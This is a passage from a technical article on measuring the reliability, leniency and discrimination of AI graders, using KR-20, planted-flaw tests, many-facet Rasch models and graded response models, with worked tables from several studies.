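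Scores may also stay high because the criterion doesn't cover the quality that someone cares about. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had a language model tidy up decompiled programs, which are hard-to-read source code reconstructed from machine code. An AI grader rated the tidied code about 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness to a reader, both on textbook functions and on new functions that Asjad wrote. But the model's gain in recovering the original variable names was only about half as large on the new functions, though the test of that difference just missed significance (p = 0.08). Code with the wrong names can still be easy to read, so these results don't show that the grader was lenient, but its scores shouldn't be treated as a measure of whether the code is right.

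### How the spread of the material changes a statistic

Standard reliability tests have the same weakness as the simple checks, but it is easier to overlook. Exam designers measure how consistently the parts of a test rank the candidates, and some researchers now apply such measures to AI graders. Louis Zhu tests this practice in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using the constructed science answers described earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each answer against a checklist of ten points, marking whether the answer made each one.

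One of the measures is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

Here K is the number of checklist points, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. None of these terms represents the grader. If the points were unrelated, their variances would add up to s² and KR-20 would be 0. If answers that earn one point tend to earn the others too, the totals spread out and KR-20 rises towards 1. In Zhu's gold verdicts, each point was present in about 55% of answers on average, and the totals had a standard deviation of 2.16. This gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52.

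On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free gold verdicts. A perfect grader would also get about 0.52 on these answers, so this mediocre value is not evidence that the grader is unreliable.

The real grader got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and almost all of the errors were lenient, but KR-20 did not reveal this. The grader accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so its TPR was 99.9%, its TNR was 89.6% and its J was about 0.90.

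The near-perfect match was partly luck. Zhu calculated that errors at the same rates, scattered at random, would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the grader's errors clustered. When a grader gives several undeserved points to the same answer, the points appear correlated and the totals spread out, so KR-20 goes up. Errors can therefore raise or lower KR-20.

Zhu then simulated graders with known error rates on sets of 210 answers. The simulation drew each answer's chance of containing any given point from a range, and the spread in the table is the width of that range. At a spread of 0, all answers have the same chance, and at 0.8 they run from very poor to very good.

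| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

At the real grader's error rate, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the answers. A grader with 10% errors on moderately varied answers gets 0.45, and one with 20% errors on more varied answers gets 0.46, so KR-20 can't be converted into an error rate unless we already know how much the answers vary.

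Psychometricians call this effect range restriction. Many reliability measures come down to a ratio:

reliability = variance of true quality/(variance of true quality + variance of errors)

If a grader's random errors have a standard deviation of one point and true quality has a standard deviation of three points, the grader's reliability is 9/10, or 0.9. If the items are all about equally good, and true quality has a standard deviation of only half a point, reliability falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the grader is just as accurate. Its expected correlation with gold labels also falls, from 0.95 to 0.45, so a low correlation on uniformly good work is weak evidence against a grader. For the same reason, Zhu objects to a fixed cut-off proposed by Choi and colleagues, who take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a grader.

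### Computing the same statistic on gold verdicts

Zhu's remedy is to compute every statistic again on the gold verdicts for the same items, which gives the value an error-free grader would have scored. If the real grader's value is close to that, we can learn little about the grader from its value.

The comparison also shows that two statistics can be mistaken for accuracy. Both were mediocre for the gold verdicts, which are error-free, and slightly higher for the grader's. On Zhu's answers, with a pass mark of five points, the grader's pass-or-fail decisions matched the gold ones 92.8% of the time. The dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60 for the grader and 0.54 for the gold verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often a decision would match the one based on the whole pool. It was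 0.81 for the grader and 0.78 for the gold verdicts.

Comparing scores with the gold labels also works for the simple checks. In Zhu's data, 9 of the grader's 180 totals reached the maximum of 10, compared with 6 of the gold totals. Most of the top scores were therefore deserved. In the earlier example, the squeezing grader's standard deviation of 1.08 looks suspicious only when compared with the gold labels' 2.16.

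Teams with gold verdicts can also measure error rates directly, which is more useful than calculating any of the coefficients. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite first. However, these figures come from one grader and 13 questions. The error rate also excludes 30 answers for which the grader's output was unusable, and would be 18.3% if all the verdicts on those answers counted as wrong.

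### Adding items that should score badly

A team without gold labels can test a grader by damaging sound work in known ways and to different degrees, mixing the damaged items in with the ordinary ones, and checking whether the scores fall. A grader that discriminates should score the damaged versions lower, and the badly damaged ones lowest, while a grader that approves everything will approve these too. Even a test with 20 damaged items can be decisive, because if a grader approves all of them, one can be 95% confident that its TNR on items like them is below 14%.

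Sometimes bad items occur naturally, and a simple rule can find them without anyone's judgement. In the dental study, 35 responses hit the length limit and broke off, nearly all after running on into repeated, unrelated or invented text. DeShong and colleagues compared these responses' scores with those of 365 complete responses from the same two versions of the coach.

| Grader | Share of top scores, relevance (all responses) | Relevance: truncated | Relevance: complete | Instruction following: truncated | Instruction following: complete |
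|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 97.3% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.0% | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.1% | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.96 |

Granite and Gemma gave nearly the same share of top scores for relevance, so the simple checks would barely distinguish them. But Gemma's average fell by more than a third on the truncated responses, while Granite's hardly changed. The comparison also gives little reason to think GPT-6.1 Sol is lenient. The four combinations in which its scores were constant all involved versions of the coach that produced no truncated responses, and its scores for instruction following did fall when there was something to penalise.

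The test is rough because it included only 35 truncated responses, all from one of the two underlying models, and no expert graded any of them. Granite's correctness score was also flat (0.94 for both groups), which may be defensible if the feedback was correct before the text ran on. But a near-perfect relevance score is harder to defend for a response that ends in unrelated text.

A drop in scores shows that a grader detected something, but judging whether the drop is large enough requires a reference. Asjad had one person rate 20 pairs of raw and tidied programs that the AI grader had also rated. Their scores for overall usefulness had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both usually preferred the tidied version. But the average gap between the two versions was 1.25 points for the person and 3.45 for the AI grader, mostly because the AI grader gave the raw code much lower scores than the person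 did. The person had no experience of this kind of work, so either could be wrong about the size of the gap. Because a grader can spread its scores more widely than a human does, a large drop on damaged items doesn't prove that the grader is well calibrated.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws are often too easy to spot. On an earlier version of Zhu's answers, graders from the same model family reached correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the gold totals, which left almost no errors to study. Zhu made the task harder with decoys, related sentences that missed a required point. When an answer lacked a point, a decoy of about the same length replaced the missing sentence 65% of the time.

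The decoys also made it harder for a grader to succeed by relying on superficial features. If damaged items are shorter, a grader that rewards length will seem to detect the damage. Zhu reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The number of sentences in an answer still had a correlation of 0.63 with its gold total.

A grader can also catch one kind of flaw and miss another. One of Zhu's answers, about how a refrigerator works, contained a decoy saying that evaporation releases heat into the interior. The grader correctly withheld credit for the point the decoy had replaced, but it gave credit for mentioning an expansion valve, which the answer never did. Although this is a single case, a test that planted only false statements would have missed the error, so it seems wise to plant omissions as well.

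Zhu says even the harder version was closer to spotting sentences than to checking facts, and real rubrics would probably produce more errors. The grader rejected 89.6% of the absent points, whereas most of Jain and colleagues' graders rejected less than 25% of the invalid code feedback, which contained errors that models had made naturally. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a TNR measured on planted flaws holds for natural ones, or the reverse. The graders and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between the two kinds of flaw.

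Natural flaws may be harder to catch than planted ones because a model's unintended errors usually look right to that model, and may also look right to a similar model acting as the grader. This would fit the tendency of Jain and colleagues' graders to miss the same invalid feedback.

A planted-flaw test is much more informative when a grader fails it than when it passes. A grader that approves obviously damaged work is almost certainly no better on subtle errors, but one that catches the damage may still miss most of the errors that matter. A team can make a pass more informative by planting mistakes that the graded system has made, though someone first has to find those mistakes without relying on the grader.

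## How does a many-facet Rasch model separate a grader's leniency from the quality of the work?

A high average score can come from a lenient grader or from good work, and you can't tell which from one grader's scores alone. If several graders score some of the same items, the many-facet Rasch model can use those shared items to estimate how good each item is and how severe each grader is, on one scale. Exam researchers developed the model for human examiners, and several studies have applied it to AI graders.

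### From test questions to graders

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in which the log-odds of a person answering a test question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer, and are measured in logits. A 50% chance is 0 logits, a 73% chance is about 1 logit and an 88% chance is about 2.

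Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a page by the statistician John Michael Linacre, traces what came next. Andrich and Masters extended the model to scales with several ordered scores in 1978 and 1982, and Linacre added the grader in 1989. Each influence on the score, such as the item, the grader or the criterion, is a "facet". For two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, the model is

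ln(P(c + 1)/P(c)) = θ − α − δ − τ

where

- θ is the quality of the item
- α is the severity of the grader, so a lenient grader has a negative α
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion
- τ is the threshold between the two scores, which is high if graders rarely take that step.

A pass-or-fail verdict has only one threshold, which can be set to 0. If the criterion's difficulty is also 0, the log-odds of a pass equal the item's quality minus the grader's severity.

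| Grader's severity | Chance of passing an item of quality 1 | Chance of passing an item of quality 4 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Each logit of leniency multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7. This barely changes an excellent item's chance of passing, since nearly every grader would pass it anyway, but it greatly raises a borderline item's chance. Leniency in this model therefore raises scores by different amounts, with the smallest effect near the ends of the scale, where scores have little room to move.

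### How quality cancels out

The simplest case shows why shared items are enough to separate leniency from quality. Suppose graders A and B each pass or fail the same items. For an item of quality θ, the odds of a pass are exp(θ − α_A) from A and exp(θ − α_B) from B. If the two verdicts are independent given the item's quality, then

P(only A passes it)/P(only B passes it) = exp(θ − α_A)/exp(θ − α_B) = exp(α_B − α_A)

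The quality θ cancels out. Items on which the two graders agree carry no information about which is more lenient, and the split among the rest depends only on the difference in severity. If A alone passes 32 items and B alone passes 8, A is more lenient by an estimated ln(32/8), or about 1.4 logits. A better batch would contain more items that both graders pass, but the expected ratio would still be 4 to 1.

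The independence assumption is doubtful for AI graders because they tend to miss the same flaws, as Jain and colleagues' graders did with code feedback. If two graders share an error, the model attributes it to the item's quality, and if the whole panel shares it, agreement among the graders can't reveal it.

### Fitting the model to a whole panel

With more graders and more scores, a computer program estimates quality, severity, difficulty and the thresholds together. It starts with rough values and uses them to calculate each grader's expected total score. If a grader's actual total is higher, the program lowers that grader's severity. It adjusts the other values in the same way and repeats the process until the expected totals match the actual ones.

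The model can separate leniency from quality only if the graders are linked. If one grader scores only batch 1 and another only batch 2, a difference between their averages could come from the graders or the batches, and no statistical method can separate the two. The links can be indirect. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) analysed an exam in which 15 judges rated 287 laboratory technicians. Three judges rated each candidate, with each judge rating a different third of the tasks, and the combinations of judges varied between candidates. This linked all the judges even though no two of them rated the same piece of work.

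The correction for severity can be large in a design like this. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another scored 33, but the first had a slightly higher estimated ability, at 0.43 logits, because their judges were harsher. If the pass mark had been 30 on the raw totals, only the second candidate would have passed.

In a typical AI panel, where every grader scores every item on every criterion, correcting for leniency doesn't change the ranking. The same lenient and severe graders have scored each item, so the model ranks the items exactly as their raw totals do. The model still estimates each grader's severity, but comparing the graders' averages gives nearly the same information. The model is most useful when graders have scored different items, for instance because a team can't afford to run its most expensive grader on everything.

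The estimates also need a zero point. Adding one logit to every item's quality and every grader's severity leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scores can't determine where zero is. A common choice is to set the graders' average severity to 0. Each grader's severity then measures only how much harsher or milder it is than the panel average, so equally lenient graders would all get about 0. Finding out whether the whole panel is lenient requires setting the zero with human scores or other gold labels.

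Another common output is separation reliability:

separation reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error)/variance of the estimates

For items, a separation reliability near 1 means the panel consistently separates better work from worse, though not necessarily correctly. For graders, it means they clearly differ in severity, which is usually a problem. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a handbook chapter by Thomas Eckes, analyzes an exam in which 18 trained raters scored German essays by 307 candidates. The raters' separation reliability was 0.98, and their severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range among the candidates.

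### Comparing observed and expected scores

Severity says nothing about whether a grader follows the quality of the work. For that, analysts look at how far its scores fall from the model's expectations. The fitted model gives an expected score e for each item, and a variance w that represents how much the score should vary around e by chance. If x is the score the grader actually gave, the two standard statistics are

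outfit = average of (x − e)²/w

infit = Σ(x − e)²/Σw

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Suppose a grader has an 88% chance of passing an item. In the average that gives outfit, a pass counts as 0.14 and a fail as 7.4, so the average is about 1 if fails occur 12% of the time. Because one surprising verdict counts so heavily, outfit is sensitive to a few outliers. Infit gives more weight to scores that were hard to predict, so it responds more to a general pattern.

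Values well above 1 mean that the scores are more erratic than the model predicts, and values well below 1 mean that they are too regular. The Council of Europe chapter cites 0.5 to 1.5 as a rule of thumb for acceptable values, and 0.7 to 1.3 as a stricter one. It treats low values as a possible sign of "central tendency", where the grader avoids the ends of the scale.

### What weak graders look like

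The table applies these formulas to artificial graders that give scores of 0, 1 or 2, with thresholds at −1 and +1. They grade a large batch containing equal numbers of items with qualities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 logits. The calculation treats these qualities as known, which would be nearly true if many good graders had also scored the items.

| Grader | Severity | Infit | Outfit | Correlation with quality |
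|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Follows the model but is lenient | −2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Always gives the whole score nearest to the expected one | 0 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Scores at random | 0 | 2.87 | 3.22 | 0 |
| Always gives a 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.04 | undefined |
| Gives a 2 to a random 95% of items and a 1 to the rest | −4.75 | 1.10 | about 5 | 0 |
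| Always gives a 2 | no finite value | none | none | undefined |

The random grader is easy to spot because both of its fit statistics are far above 1. The grader that always gives the middle score is hard to spot because its infit and outfit are acceptable even under the stricter rule, although its scores contain no information.

The infit of a grader that always gives a middle score also depends on the range of quality in the batch. If the items ranged only from −1 to 1 logit, its infit would be 0.21, well below either cut-off. The model predicts scores near the middle for mediocre items, but with more variation than this grader shows. When the batch also contains very good and very bad items, the grader's errors on them make up for the missing variation and bring its infit back towards 1.

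The best grader can also have a low infit. The grader that always gives the nearest whole score has the highest correlation with quality in the table, but its infit is only 0.31 because its scores lack the random variation the model predicts. Winsteps describes the model as treating raters as independent experts, not "scoring machines". An AI grader that gives nearly the same score every time it runs is closer to a scoring machine, so a low infit is weak evidence that it avoids the ends of the scale.

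The grader that gives a 2 to nearly everything has a normal infit. Its outfit averages about 5 but depends on a handful of scores, because the grader gives only about five 1s in a batch of 100 items. Each 1 adds about 3 to the outfit if it lands on one of the best items, but only 0.05 if it lands on one of the worst. The same useless grader can therefore have a very high outfit in one batch and an acceptable one in the next.

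If a grader gives nothing but top scores, the model can't estimate its severity. In the two-grader formula, there is no item that only the other grader passes, so the ratio has a zero in the denominator and its logarithm is infinite. Likewise, no finite severity makes the grader's expected total reach the maximum. Some fitting methods still report a finite number. For example, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) added a weak penalty on large estimates, which would keep this grader's severity finite. But the penalty would then determine how lenient the grader appeared, and the fit statistics would be meaningless because none of its scores could be unexpected under the model.

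All these difficulties arise because the model assumes that every grader responds equally strongly to quality and that graders differ only in severity. It has no parameter for a grader that responds weakly or not at all, so a flat grader can show up only as misfit, and sometimes it doesn't show up at all. Models that add such a parameter fall outside the Rasch family.

The correlation between a grader's scores and the estimated qualities is a better check. In the table it is 0.56 for the lenient grader that follows the model and 0 for the one that gives nearly all 2s. It's best to estimate the qualities without the grader under test, because including its scores would inflate the correlation, especially in a small panel.

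### Two human examples

In the German essay exam, Rater 01's scores look suspicious, but the rater's fit statistics were acceptable under the stricter rule (infit 0.96, outfit 1.23). Rater 01 and Rater 14 scored the same 20 essays. Rater 01 put all 20 in the top two of four levels, whereas Rater 14 put 11 in the second-lowest level. They gave the same level to only two essays, and their levels correlated at 0.21.

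The severity estimates were more informative than the fit statistics. Rater 01 was one of the most lenient in the group, at −2.23 logits, and Rater 14 was among the harshest, at +1.83. This difference in severity explains much of the disagreement. The fit statistics alone gave no reason to check whether Rater 01 was also poor at distinguishing good essays from bad, and twenty essays are too few to tell.

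A more flexible version of the model, which gives each grader personal thresholds between the scores, can hide a weak grader's misfit. In the laboratory exam, the four most lenient judges gave unusually many top ratings, and their fit statistics were between 1.22 and 1.33. When Linacre and colleagues gave each judge personal thresholds, those statistics fell to between 0.90 and 1.08, although the ratings hadn't changed. A grader that always gives the middle score would fit perfectly in this version, because its thresholds would be set to match how rarely it gives any other score. It seems better to start with thresholds that all graders share when looking for weak graders.

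### Twelve AI graders on the same essays

Sunkavalli fitted the model to what is probably the most complete set of AI essay scores so far. Each of the 12 graders scored all the Portuguese essays three times on five criteria, and the human score set the zero point. The 219-point range in the graders' average totals had a 95% interval of 212 to 226.

The graders' severity spanned a range of 2.72 logits. Taken at face value, this means that for the same essay and criterion, the most lenient grader's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 15 times those of the most severe grader.

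The table shows six of the graders. A positive severity in logits means the grader is harsh, whereas a positive difference in points means it is lenient. The last column comes from a second test, in which 11 of the graders scored 1,400 English essays on four tasks. Two trained raters had scored each essay.

| Grader | Portuguese: points relative to the human score | Portuguese: severity in logits | Portuguese: correlation with the human score | English: difference from the raters' average, as % of the scale |
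|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | −0.38 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | +0.28 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | +0.68 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | +1.74 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | +1.83 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | +2.34 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On the English essays, all 11 graders were more severe than the trained raters on every task. The gap between the most lenient and most severe grader was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the task, while the two trained raters differed by 1% at most. Comparing the extremes of 11 graders with only two raters exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared the standard deviations of their severities, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the graders as for the trained raters.

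The graders' severity didn't carry over from the Portuguese essays to the English ones. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient grader in Portuguese, but in English it was slightly harsher than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe grader in Portuguese. The human references also differed, which may explain part of the change. But changing only the rubric, so that the graders gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, moved severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the rubric mostly preserved the order of severity in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but much less so in English (0.56). A severity estimate therefore seems to describe a grader with a particular prompt and task, and a team that changes either would need to measure it again.

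### How much of the variation is severity?

Sunkavalli also divided the variance of the Portuguese scores among its sources. The standard deviations in the last column are the square roots of the estimated variances.

| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% | 117 |
| Severity of the graders | 16.7% | 64 |
| Disagreement between graders about particular essays | 14.3% | 59 |
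| Variation between repeated runs | 7.8% | 43 |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% | 29 |
| Severity of a grader on a particular topic | 1.0% | 16 |

Severity was the largest source of variation after the essays. Disagreement about particular essays was nearly as large, and adjusting each grader's scores by a constant can't remove it. If grader A prefers essay 1 and grader B prefers essay 2, subtracting each grader's severity doesn't change either preference.

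Repeated runs matter less, because a single run was enough for nine of the 12 graders to reach a reliability of 0.80. That figure measures how closely a grader's runs agree with each other, so it can't show that the scores are right.

The same caution applies to the largest row, which represents differences between essays that the graders broadly agree on. These may not be differences in quality. The correlations of about 0.5 with the human scores suggest that the graders and the humans were judging partly different things, although noise in the human scores also lowers these correlations. On the English essays, the best grader's correlation with one trained rater was between 0.51 and 0.69, while the other trained rater's correlation with that same rater was between 0.62 and 0.77.

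The Rasch model fitted these data badly, with infit values from 0.11 to 0.78, all below the expected 1. The model assumes that an essay's five criterion scores are independent once quality, severity and difficulty are accounted for, but the five scores came from a single response and tended to rise and fall together. Sunkavalli therefore treats the model as a convenient description and checks the severity results against plain averages, which put the graders in the same order. An infit of 0.5 would be a poor reason to suspect a particular grader here, because the whole panel's scores are more regular than the model predicts.

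### Does severity change which grader looks best?

If graders differ so much in severity, correcting for it might change which one agrees best with people. Sunkavalli tested this with quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Unlike correlation, kappa falls when a grader is consistently too harsh. Sunkavalli estimated each grader's severity on a random half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the graders by kappa before and after the correction.

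Sixteen of the 66 pairs of graders changed order, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 in kappa, and chance could easily have produced reversals of up to 0.107 among that many pairs. The test therefore found no convincing change in the ranking. It could have missed reversals smaller than about 0.11, a wide margin given that the top five graders were all within 0.031 of one another.

This result about ranking graders suggests that a team can reasonably choose a grader by how well it follows human scores and then deal with its severity separately. Severity still matters, because a grader that is 189 points too harsh will fail many students at a fixed pass mark, wherever it ranks.

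### Fit statistics for ten older models

*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) reports fit statistics for each grader, so we can use its results to test how useful those statistics are. Ten models and two certified human raters scored 120 short texts in Chinese by 30 American college students, on a scale from 0 to 6. One of the human raters had first given each model examples and guidance. The models are now old, but that doesn't affect the comparison between statistics.

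The table gives results for overall scores from seven of the 12 raters. The last column is Cronbach's alpha, a version of KR-20 for scores with more than two values. Here it measures how consistently a rater's scores ranked the students across the four writing tasks.

| Rater | Severity in logits | Infit | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater 2 | −0.81 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
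| Human rater 1 | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.14 | 1.41 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT 4o | +0.10 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI o1 | +0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 | +1.25 | 1.22 | 0.35 |

The raters clearly differed in severity. The standard error of each estimate was 0.11 logits, which gives a separation reliability of about 0.95 for the 12 raters. Gemini 2.0 was by far the harshest, with an average score of about 2.5 out of 6, compared with 3.9 from human rater 2. The zero point was the average severity of the 12 raters, so adding or removing a severe model would shift every other rater's estimate.

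Infit was a poor guide to which grader was weakest. Gemini 2.0 had by far the lowest alpha and, on three of the four tasks, the lowest agreement with both human raters. Its severity would lower agreement but shouldn't affect alpha much, so it probably also discriminated poorly. Yet its infit of 1.22 was within the 0.7 to 1.3 range that Jiao and colleagues accepted. ChatGPT 3.5's infit of 1.36 was outside that range, although its alpha equalled that of human rater 1.

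The two human raters also broke the rule, but their infit was too low rather than too high. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as a slight central tendency. It could equally mean that the humans were more consistent than most of the models, which would also make their scores look too regular. The humans' agreement with each other supports this second reading. Their weighted kappa was between 0.57 and 0.87 on the four tasks, and two raters who gave nearly everyone a middle score would not usually agree so far beyond chance.

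These results come from only 30 students. Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) say in the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, that the sample is too small to rank the models.

### Severity on a scale set by humans

In *Rating the Raters* (August 2026), Sachdeva and Boudol based the scale, including its zero point, on human ratings. They used an existing collection of social media comments that 11,143 annotators had rated on ten questions about hate speech. For 70 of these comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, they fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from the human ratings. They estimated only the AI graders' severities and thresholds, so a bias shared by all the AI graders would still show up.

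All nine of their main graders had lower severity than the median human. Lower severity normally means leniency, but a high score in this study means a comment is hateful, so these graders were stricter than people in the everyday sense and condemned comments more readily. Before comparing graders' severity across studies, it is worth checking whether a high score means the work is good or something is wrong with it.

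More capable models tended to be closer to the human level of severity. Across 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability. Reversing the order of the questions made only the four least capable of the nine main graders significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answer. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, where the odds changed by a factor of 1.84.

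A single severity figure also hid differences between the questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of grader and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine graders applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity would predict, but they were mostly more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Averaging a grader's answers across the questions would make it look more typical than it was on any of them.

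When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to the AI scores alone, they also found that the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. On a working scale, each step towards "strongly agree" should need a more hateful comment than the last. The graders still agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They may have treated the five answers more like a yes-or-no choice, in which case merging some of the answers would lose little information.

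### Quality according to the panel

In an October 2026 study, Cong and colleagues showed how far an AI panel's measure of quality can be from a human one. They had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, then fitted the model separately to these ratings and to those of eight people. The separation reliability of the summaries was 0.95 for the AI graders and 0.86 for the people. The AI panel therefore separated the summaries more consistently, which is partly to be expected because it had more than twice as many graders.

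But the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Some of the disagreement came from weak raters among both the models and the humans. When Cong and colleagues kept only the seven largest models and the three human experts, the rank correlation rose to 0.69.

They also looked at which ratings remained surprising after the Rasch model had accounted for quality, severity and the difficulty of the criterion. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the size of the gaps between observed and expected scores. The averages for people and AI graders were barely correlated (0.15), and using only the larger AI models and the experts didn't raise the correlation.

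The AI graders' scores were least predictable on consistency, which measures whether the source article supports the summary. On this criterion, about 75% of summaries had gaps above the AI panel's median, while 51% had gaps above the human panel's median. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. A careless grader checking a summary against its source can approve a fluent but false sentence, so it would make sense to send more consistency ratings to a person. But the gaps can't show which graders were careless, because a large gap could equally come from one good grader that noticed an error the rest of the panel missed.

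## How can each grader's power to discriminate be estimated?

A rater model can measure discrimination if it gives each grader a slope, instead of assuming, as the Rasch model does, that all graders respond equally strongly to quality. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, multiply the right-hand side of the Rasch formula by a slope, a. For two neighbouring scores,

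log-odds of the higher score = a × (quality − severity − difficulty − threshold)

A grader with a slope of 2 responds twice as strongly to a difference in quality as one with a slope of 1. Uto and Ueno call the slope "consistency", because a grader with a low slope gives scattered scores to work of similar quality. They also give each grader its own thresholds, which capture "range restriction", the habit of overusing a few points on the scale. Each task also has a slope, which is multiplied by the grader's slope to give *a*.

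Different sets of parameter values can produce the same predictions in this model. For example, doubling every grader's slope and halving every task's slope leaves the predictions unchanged, as does making every task one unit harder and every grader one unit more lenient. Uto and Ueno therefore require the task slopes to multiply to 1, the task difficulties to sum to 0, and each grader's thresholds to sum to 0. They also assume that quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

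This last choice makes a slope depend on the items graded. The slope measures a grader's response to one standard deviation of quality in the batch, so if the same graders score a batch whose quality varies half as much, all their slopes halve. Slopes are comparable between graders that scored the same items, but not between studies.

Estimating a grader's slope also takes more data than estimating its severity. In Uto and Ueno's simulations with five graders, three tasks and 30 examinees, the typical error was 0.39 for slope and 0.09 for severity. With five tasks and 100 examinees, the errors fell to 0.13 and 0.08.

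### Ten graders with known habits

Uto and Ueno tested the model on 34 university students who wrote essays on four topics and graded one another's essays from 1 to 5. Ten other students then graded the essays, following instructions to grade in particular ways.

| Instruction | Estimated slope | Estimated severity |
|---|---|---|
| Read each essay for at most 15 seconds (three graders) | 1.16, 1.34, 1.18 | −0.28, −0.60, +0.04 |
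| Give 2s and 4s to more than half the essays | 0.98 | −0.07 |
| Give 1s and 4s to more than half | 0.36 | +0.80 |
| Give 1s and 5s to more than half | 0.41 | −0.38 |
| Give 1s, 2s and 4s to more than half | 0.41 | +0.24 |
| Grade strictly (two graders) | 0.72, 0.43 | +0.77, +0.81 |
| Grade leniently | 1.56 | −0.67 |

The ordinary students' slopes ranged from 0.46 to 1.76, so the lenient grader had one of the highest slopes in the study. The model correctly identified the strict and lenient graders, and three of the four graders with restricted scores had low slopes.

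The hurried readers' results are harder to interpret. Uto and Ueno expected these readers to be inconsistent, but the readers' slopes were above average. Perhaps 15 seconds was enough to judge these essays. The readers may also have relied on something obvious, such as length, that the other graders rewarded too. The model can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures quality by what the graders broadly agree on.

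### The graded response model

The graded response model is another common way to include a slope. It describes the chance of a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Here θ is the item's quality and bₖ is the quality at which the grader has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more. Pass-or-fail verdicts have only one threshold, b, and the formula gives the chance of a pass.

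*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the grader forms an impression equal to the item's quality plus random noise, and that the score depends on which thresholds the impression exceeds. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8/a, where a is the grader's slope. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, a grader with a slope of 1.5 has noise of about 1.2, and one with a slope of 0.3 has noise of about 6, which obscures nearly all the differences between items.

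Uto and Ueno describe a version for several graders that fixes one grader's slope at 1 and its severity at 0, then measures the others against it. A grader that might itself discriminate poorly would be an unwise choice for this reference.

### Why a sharp grader can still be uninformative

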